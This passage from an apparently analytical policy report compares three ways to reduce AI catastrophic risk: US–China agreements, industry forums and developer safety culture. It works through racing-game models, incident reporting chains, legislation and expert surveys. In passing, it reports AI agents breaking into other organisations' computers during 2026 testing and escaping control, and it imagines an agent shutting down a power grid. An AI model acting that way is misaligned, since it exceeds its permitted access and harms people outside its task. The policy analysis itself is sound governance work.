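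If L is 100, both developers do better when both are careful than when both are careless. But each can get 55.4 by cheating on a careful rival, compared with 52 for keeping its word. To deter cheating, the expected penalty has to be more than 3.4. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, so the penalty itself has to exceed 6.8 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, or 34 if they catch one in ten.

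Even that is enough only if each developer is sure the other will be careful. A developer that expects its rival to be careless gets 5.4 from being careful and 28 from being careless, so only an expected penalty above 22.6 would change its choice.

When L is above about 125, a developer no longer gains by cheating when its rival is careful, so both can stay careful without a penalty for cheating. Each still has to trust the other, because a developer that is careful alone will probably lose the race. They need less trust if they expect a catastrophe to do more harm.

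| Loss from a catastrophe (L) | What makes care the better choice |
|---|---|
| 100 | A penalty for carelessness |
| 150 | At least 87% confidence that the rival will be careful |
| 200 | At least 68% confidence |
| 500 | At least 25% confidence |
| 1,700 | Nothing more, since care pays even against a careless rival |

Whether developers need enforcement or only trust therefore depends on their beliefs about harm. Each channel can change a different part of the calculation. Employees who report dangers can convince their managers that L is higher than the managers thought. A forum can give its members reasons to trust one another. A treaty with inspections and penalties could deter cheating by developers in another country, whom an American forum cannot punish.

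But L is the developer's own loss, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A company also can't pay more compensation than it can afford, so Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to the largest disasters. Society could therefore have very good reasons to want shared care even if developers still needed the threat of a penalty to provide it.

Developers may also disagree about L. Suppose one puts it at 100 and the other at 500. The first will cheat unless someone punishes it. If the second expects this, it will be careless too, because its payoff would be −68.6 if it were careful and −52 if it were careless. The heads of leading AI companies disagree in a similar way about how dangerous their technology is. A penalty that changed only the first developer's behaviour could make both developers careful.

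### Which information helps

Developers can trust each other more if they can see each other's precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues find that a race usually becomes more dangerous when developers know more about each other's abilities.

In their model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. The chance that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The teams' enmity towards each other ranges from 0, when they don't mind a rival winning, to 1, when a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster.

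If two teams have the maximum enmity and their skill can vary between 0 and 1, the chance of a disaster is 50% when neither knows either team's skill. When both know both teams' skill, the chance rises to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. Halving the enmity then reduces the chance to 42%. With five teams that don't know anyone's skill, the chance is 80%, compared with 50% for two.

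A forum should therefore be more willing to share flaws and precautions than information about who is ahead. The two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a useful alert about an escaped agent may also reveal how advanced the developer's models are.

### What the two-developer example leaves out

Real developers deal with one another repeatedly, so a company that cheats may lose its rivals' future cooperation. The example includes only a single choice, which makes cooperation look harder than it is. Repeated dealings are less reassuring if AI improves so suddenly that one release decides the race.

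The example's other omissions make cooperation look too easy. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can choose many levels of safety, may neglect it without meaning to, and may not know whether a rival is keeping an agreement. The example also has only two developers, who are equally skilled. It includes no danger before one of them wins, but in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during testing.

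Being first may also be worth less than the example assumes. Later companies can learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite arguments that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. If winning were worth less, companies would be less tempted to be careless. The example helps show which beliefs and incentives matter, but its percentages are not forecasts.

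### The reporting chain behind an incident channel

If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese company's computers, Washington can warn Beijing only after information has passed through several hands:

1. An employee notices the problem and reports it.
2. Managers understand what it means and tell the government.
3. The responsible agency passes it to the officials who run the channel.
4. Those officials send a warning, and someone in Beijing reads it.

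If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, the whole chain works about 41% of the time. A perfect connection between the two capitals would raise this to only about 51%, because the first three steps could still fail.

In the Hugging Face incident, the chain broke near the beginning, because warnings inside OpenAI did not reach the people who could have acted. If the victim had been a Chinese company that disclosed the attack as promptly as Hugging Face did, the Chinese government would have known about it four days before OpenAI could tell the US government where it came from.

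VOA reported that Triolo advised putting domestic reporting rules first. The advice is convincing, but it is an expert's opinion about a channel that is not known to have been used for a real alert.

Existing American reporting deadlines, which in California range from 24 hours to 15 days, are too slow for a crisis between countries. The Frontier Model Forum wants deadlines to leave time for thorough analysis, because rushed reports can be unreliable. That makes sense for a report on why an agent escaped. But a government that suspects an attack needs to hear quickly that nobody ordered it, even if the cause is still unknown. A short notice within hours and a full report later could serve both purposes.

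Reporting also needs someone who can act on the reports. The obvious American candidate is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described a centre with no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

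This arrangement could get an urgent warning to the president faster. It could also encourage officials to soften a warning that would embarrass an American company or the administration, so Beijing might trust the centre's explanations less.

The first step depends on whether employees feel safe. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would ban retaliation against current and former staff and independent contractors who disclose certain dangers. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), these include security flaws that could let a foreign entity steal AI technology and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

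### Standards that a treaty could adopt

A treaty that limited dangerous AI abilities would need an agreed way to measure them. Developers have the models, the computers and many of the experts, so an industry forum could work out a test before governments negotiated over it. If American and Chinese laboratories ran the same test on the same model and got similar results, negotiators would have firmer evidence than each side's assurances.

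For AI, this link is still conjecture. No known agreement between the United States and China adopts a standard from a developers' forum. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the head of the US AI Safety Institute led a long presentation on measurement, transparency and monitoring, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). The talks lasted seven hours and produced no concrete agreement. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange testing methods in Shenzhen, which would be closer to such an agreement, but there is no public evidence that they have agreed on a method.

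Beijing might also see a standard written by six American companies as a way to protect those companies. Chinese experts would probably have to help write the standard, or at least be able to repeat the tests themselves.

Secrecy makes that harder. In June 2026 President Trump issued an order asking developers to give the government voluntary access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration finished a testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. The order also called for a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, as Representative Andy Ogles explained at a hearing (transcribed in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity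 and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

Some secrecy protects the tests. A developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them, and a detailed cyberattack test could help attackers. But China can't adopt a standard without reading it. The governments could publish their definitions of dangerous abilities and their scoring methods while keeping the individual questions secret.

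### A regulator in reserve

Drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, industry rules, the threat of lawsuits and pressure from customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. In the two-developer example, all four would act like the penalty for carelessness.

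The best evidence that a regulator strengthens a forum comes from INPO, which could call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when a company refused to improve. Askell and colleagues suggest this is one reason INPO is generally considered more successful than Responsible Care. The Commission's support for INPO is documented, but its effect is harder to measure because nuclear operators and chemical companies differ in many other ways.

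A credible threat of regulation can also lead companies to adopt voluntary rules. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a contest between a firm, activists who can boycott it and a government that can regulate it. In the model, the firm regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott when there is no regulator, and to head off public regulation when there is one. However, the firm has no reason to go further than it must to avoid the law.

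That threat became more credible in the United States in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that many of them promised to investigate AI companies. From January they can demand documents and testimony without the president's approval. A law that Trump opposed would be much harder to pass, since neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Developers planning a Standards Authority therefore face a stronger threat of investigation than of federal regulation. We don't yet know whether this will make the Authority's rules stricter.

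### When voluntary rules displace law

The threat of a law can lead companies to write voluntary rules, which can then make the law less likely. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the second effect with separate experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials reacted when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes.

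Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Full membership also extends a forum's rules to careless companies, so a forum with every developer in it could be both the most useful and the most likely to displace a law.

The experiments measured people's responses to programmes, so they don't show how often such programmes have stopped a law. Other experiments, on practices such as cage-free egg production, found that a company's announcement can instead increase support for a law requiring the practice, although the effect depends on people's politics.

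How much displacement matters depends on how likely the law was and how much more it would have achieved. Suppose a law that would cut a risk by 40% has a 50% chance of passing. On average, it would reduce the risk by 20%. A voluntary code would cut the risk by 10%, but only if the law failed, because the law would replace it. The table shows how the code changes the average reduction.

| Chance of the law without the code | Chance of the law with the code | Average reduction without the code | Average reduction with the code |
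|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| 10% | 0% | 4% | 10% |

In the first case the code helps because it barely reduces the chance of a law. In the second it does more harm than good. In the third it helps even though it rules out a law, because a law was unlikely anyway.

Under a president who rejects AI regulation, American voluntary rules looked most like the third case. The November elections may have moved them closer to the first two. Delay can also be harmful even if a law eventually passes. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays, and AI developers could release several generations of models in a year.

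The White House Accord shows little sign so far of having satisfied the public. Lau and colleagues report that just over a month after six companies signed it, more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs rather than catastrophic risk. Displacement has been documented in environmental experiments, but for AI it is still only a plausible danger.

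### Secrecy and the people who report

Governments that treat AI as a strategic asset have good reasons to guard it. In January 2026, a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in a company conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes both cases and reports a campaign group's warning that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information.

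The same precautions can discourage people from reporting dangers. A foreign researcher who already feels under suspicion may hesitate to contact an outside evaluator. If the government classifies a test, an engineer who thinks a model failed might risk prosecution by telling a journalist or even a safety researcher. Her managers could then play down the problem with less fear of being contradicted, and the warning might never reach the incident channel.

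The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers is only weak evidence for this link, because the dispute concerned company secrets and nothing public suggests that the government had classified them.

Official secrecy about AI testing is well documented. The American testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and the White House framework is confidential. There is no public case of national-security rules silencing an AI employee who wanted to report a danger, although such a case would be hard to detect. The risk is serious enough to justify approved outside inspectors with security clearances, with whom employees may discuss secret results.

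Security and openness can also support each other. The pending whistleblower bill would protect people who report flaws that a foreign thief could exploit. A worker who reported an unguarded server, for example, would help both the company's safety and the country's security.

### Cooperation against a rival's companies

The Frontier Model Forum's members share information about Chinese companies that copy their models. This could make diplomacy harder, because Chinese officials may conclude that American developers say "safety" when they mean protecting their lead. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified at the June hearing where Ogles listed copying by Chinese developers among the risks to national security. Ogles also said his committee had opened a joint investigation into the spread of Chinese AI models.

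None of this proves that the Forum's work has harmed the talks. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that Beijing complained in 2024 about American "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI, but those complaints were about government measures. Bloomberg notes that Chinese officials attended the Geneva talks on the day Washington announced new tariffs, including a quadrupled rate on electric vehicles. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead after new American chip controls. Government pressure has clearly soured the tone of the talks without ending them, but it is conjecture that a forum of private companies could do the same.

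Stopping copying could still make a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows how skilled the teams are, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the chance of a disaster is 40%. If a campaign against copying increased the lead to 0.4 without changing enmity, the risk would fall to 20%. But if the campaign also raised enmity to 0.8, the safety level would drop to 0.5 and the risk would rise to 50%.

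The Forum could limit this conflict by keeping its work on copying separate from its warnings about dangerous flaws. American developers could then warn a Chinese company about an urgent flaw in its model without first settling their dispute over copying. Members would have to decide what they could safely reveal, since a description of the flaw might also help an attacker. Even a few warnings would give Chinese developers some evidence that the Forum's concern for safety was genuine.

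## The three channels compared on the same risks

Each channel works better against some risks than others. For example, the staff running a test can stop it before an agent escapes, but only a government can assure another government that nobody ordered an attack.

### Five dangers and three channels

Each cell below gives what a channel could do, what limits it, and a grade for the evidence. "Moderate" means records from AI or a similar field show specific changes in behaviour. "Weak" means the records have other plausible explanations or come from a very different setting. "Argument only" means the claim is supported only by reasoning.

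| Danger | Bilateral agreement | Industry forum | Safety culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of its system | A cap could prevent the training of a dangerous model, but no talks on one are known. Argument only | Members can warn each other of a fault, but the forum can't inspect them. Weak | Staff can stop a run at the first warning, but only at their own company. Moderate |
| Outsiders misuse, steal or copy a model | Police could cooperate against criminals, but neither state will help catch its own spies. Argument only | Members share jailbreaks and signs of attacks, but can't control a stolen model. Weak | Careful staff guard the weights and check the filters, but can't recall a copy. Weak |
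| Competition leads developers to cut safety work | A limit on both countries would ease the fear of a foreign rival, if each could detect cheating. Weak | A shared testing period would make care less costly, but antitrust law restricts deals on pace. Argument only | Managers can accept a delay, but a careless rival may then win. Weak |
| An AI incident becomes a conflict between states | A warning can show that nobody ordered an attack, if the other side answers and believes it. Moderate | Experts from several companies could help trace an agent, but can't speak for a government. Argument only | Prompt reports give officials something to pass on, but staff can't make them send it. Weak |
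| Armed forces leave decisions to AI | Governments can restrict their own forces, but can't inspect each other's software. Weak | Companies could jointly refuse certain uses, but an army can find another supplier. Argument only | Officers can question a machine's advice, but developers have little influence over them. Weak |

The channels also act on loss of control at different times. A treaty cap would apply before training starts, while a safety culture works during training and testing. A forum helps mainly after one company has made a mistake, by keeping others from repeating it, so it would act too late if the first mistake caused the catastrophe.

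A treaty on loss of control might also have to define the term. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, it appears in California's law, a US Senate bill, the EU's code of practice and some companies' policies, but officials have no shared definition they can act on. A cap on computing power partly avoids this problem, because inspectors can count operations without agreeing on what loss of control means.

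Reducing the risk from stolen model weights depends almost entirely on what happens before the theft, while the developer can still decide who may open the file that holds the weights and check who has opened it.

A forum of American companies could reduce competition among its members, but the members could still cite China as a reason to hurry. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could remove that reason, though each government would still have to make its own companies comply.

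Developers have the least influence over military decisions. A company can set conditions when it sells a model, but the armed forces decide how much time an officer has to question the model's advice.

### A calculation for loss of control

The four effectiveness factors discussed earlier allow a rough comparison of the three channels on the first danger, loss of control inside a developer. The numbers below are all assumptions, chosen to show how the comparison works.

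| Factor | Treaty capping training | Industry forum | Safety culture at one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.9, because the two countries produce almost nine in ten notable models | 0.7, because it includes most leading developers but no Chinese ones | 0.3, for one developer's share of the risk |
| Arrival in time | 0.1, because negotiations have not begun | 0.6, because a forum exists but needs stronger rules | 0.8, because managers can start now |
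| Reduction if followed | 0.6, because some models below the cap could be dangerous | 0.2, because it has no inspections or penalties | 0.4, because staff would catch many faults but not all |
| Survival | 0.7, because of hidden sites and withdrawals | 0.7, because members may withhold information | 0.6, because competition wears good habits down |
| Share of total risk removed | 3.8% | 5.9% | 5.8% |

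For the treaty, 9% of the risk (0.9 × 0.1) is within its reach and still ahead when it starts. Removing 60% of that would cut the total risk by 5.4%, and 70% of this benefit survives, so the final cut is 3.8%. For the forum, 42% of the risk is within reach and still ahead, and the cut is 8.4% before any benefit is lost and 5.9% afterwards. The corresponding figures for the safety culture are 24%, 9.6% and 5.8%.

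The ranking depends on the assumptions. The treaty would overtake the forum if its chance of arriving in time rose from 0.1 to about 0.16, and at 0.4 it would remove 15% of the risk, far more than the forum or the safety culture. If the forum's reduction were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the forum would come last, at 2.9%. If the same safety culture spread to developers responsible for 60% of the risk, its effect would double to about 12%.

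The three results also cannot be added together, because each channel can only remove risk that the others have left. Their sum is 15.4%, but if the channels worked independently, together they would remove 14.7%. The total would be even lower if they prevented the same accidents, for example if a forum warned a company about a fault that its own staff would have found anyway.

The channels would remove more of the risk if they strengthened one another. For example, if honest reporting by members' staff raised the forum's reduction from 0.2 to 0.3, the forum would remove 8.8% of the risk instead of 5.9%.

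### How long each channel takes

Arrival in time matters so much that it is worth checking against the record.

| Arrangement | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Agreement signed, June 1963 | 8 months |
| SALT II | Talks opened, November 1972 | Treaty signed, 1979 | More than 6 years |
| START I | Serious negotiations began, 1985 | Treaty signed, 1991 | About 6 years |
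| US–China AI incident channel | Woodside meeting, 2023 | Political agreement, September 2026 | About 3 years |
| INPO | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Founded, December 1979 | 9 months |
| Responsible Care | Bhopal, December 1984 | Launched, October 1989 | Nearly 5 years |
| Frontier Model Forum | Founded, 2023 | Agreement to share information, March 2025 | About 2 years |
| SUBSAFE | Loss of the *Thresher*, April 1963 | Programme began, 1963 | Within months |
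| Safety at US nuclear plants | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Far fewer automatic shutdowns, early 1990s | About a decade |

SALT II and START I limited weapons, and both took several times as long as the hotline, which only carried messages. Forums and safety programmes can start within a year of an accident but can take much longer to produce results, as they did at the nuclear plants. The SALT II dates come from PBS, and the START I dates come from The National Interest's *The Five Most Important Arms-Control Agreements*.

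A signed treaty may also have to wait for ratification. On average, the United States takes about two years to send a multilateral treaty to the Senate and about two more to ratify it. About a quarter of the multilateral treaties it signs never complete the process. Political will can make ratification much faster. In 2003, the Senate approved the admission of several new NATO members about two months after the United States signed the protocols.

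If the danger from AI were spread evenly over the next ten years, a treaty that took effect after six years would have 40% of the danger still ahead of it, and one that took effect after nine years would have 10%. The calculation above uses these two values for the treaty. If most of the danger came in the next few years, both would be too high.

AI also changes while diplomats negotiate. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues assume, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 700 in six years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, said of a proposal to restrict state AI laws for three years that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

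### Could a crisis speed up a treaty?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that a crisis may be the only way to get binding international rules soon. The United States sees no reason to accept outside limits on its industry when it could regulate at home. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. A serious crisis could make doing nothing worse than cooperating, and leaders would have less time to object.

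Three past crises led to different amounts of reform. The 2007–08 financial crisis wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values and struck all the major economies at once. Governments responded with stricter bank rules and a new international body, the Financial Stability Board. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reformed how it handles cyberattacks, but few international rules followed because no institution had the authority to write them. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to few lasting systems for handling similar threats.

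From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules under four conditions:

- The harm is undeniable and its cause is clear.
- It affects all the major powers about equally.
- Governments and the public trust the technical experts.
- Institutions that can coordinate a response already exist.

Because attention soon fades, they want governments to draft treaties in advance. Their model is the Montreal Protocol's 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. A full draft was ready years before governments agreed to it in Kigali. They also recommend separate modules for different kinds of crisis, agreed "red lines" that trigger a response, and AI safety institutes with formal emergency duties.

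Scher and colleagues' treaty comes closest to such a draft for AI. But Wilkinson and colleagues want states to agree on a draft's main obligations in advance, and neither the US nor China has done this with a treaty written by researchers.

Events in 2026 support part of the argument. Alarm over Mythos revived the US–China talks, but the talks have not limited what models anyone may train. After Chernobyl, governments similarly adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents within five months but took eight years to adopt one on the safety of nuclear plants.

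An AI crisis might also harm the United States and China unequally. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese power grid, China would suffer the damage and blame would fall on the United States. Chinese leaders might conclude that they needed stronger AI of their own. Wilkinson and colleagues recognise that disputes over blame helped prevent cooperation during COVID-19, and they cite climate change as another shared danger that has not produced an adequate response.

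Rivals have also reached deep agreements without a new disaster. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* links the slow progress of the early US–Soviet talks to relations between the two countries, and notes that the pace quickened as the Cold War was ending. Better relations may therefore help a treaty as much as a crisis would.

The most serious objection is that the crisis has to be bad enough to change politics but mild enough to leave time for a treaty, and a lasting loss of control would leave no time. Preparing a draft is still sensible and takes little effort, but relying on a crisis to make governments sign it would be reckless. Wilkinson and colleagues don't claim that crises are desirable.

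Other countries could act sooner. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits (summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). They look ahead to an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Market access would give companies a commercial reason to comply, but the plan would do little about a dangerous model that a developer used only internally.

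### What experts think is feasible

In January and February 2025, the American research institute RAND asked 24 US-based experts about 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might make developers less likely to cause a catastrophe. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that the experts were not very optimistic about any category and considered most categories less feasible after three rounds than at the start.

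| Most promising | Least promising |
|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Mandatory safety standards |
| | Government restrictions on particular actors |

The experts thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues point to states, companies and non-governmental groups. They suggest disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangers.

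This result favours industry forums, but mainly because they seem achievable. The experts judged whether measures were desirable and feasible, so a low rank for mandatory audits doesn't mean audits would fail to reduce risk. The panel was also small and entirely based in the United States, and it answered more than a year before the AI break-ins of 2026.

Its forecast about the federal government has held so far. The United States still had no comprehensive AI law on 2 December 2026, according to Keith. But mandatory rules now have more support than one might expect from the panel's ranking. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties back bills that would require frontier developers to follow a risk framework, although divided government makes the timing uncertain.

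In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported the same month that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go.

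The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The version introduced in July would have barred states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reports. In November one of the bill's sponsors outlined a new version that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

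States have proved a less reliable alternative than the RAND study might suggest. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but Fiefia's Utah bill failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Such laws may now be easier to pass because Democrats won six more governorships in November. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

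Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a larger and newer Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts from many countries about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe if governments and organisations carried on as before, and again if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

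| Source of risk | Existing practices | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |

These figures cover more than mass death, since a financial loss of more than $100 billion or severe damage to democracy or privacy was also enough to count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not define the pragmatic efforts, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict law. The answers show that experts expect moderate efforts to help substantially but still leave a large risk.

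The experts gave most of the responsibility to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because developers compete with each other. This is compatible with the RAND result, since voluntary standards can be the easiest measure to adopt and still do too little.

According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose companies would be subject to a treaty, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. No known survey has asked experts to compare treaties, forums and safety cultures directly. Finke proposes asking American and Chinese experts which AI risks they see and which remedies they consider most promising. He expects contradictory answers for now, but thinks the survey could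 reveal unexpected agreement between the two countries.
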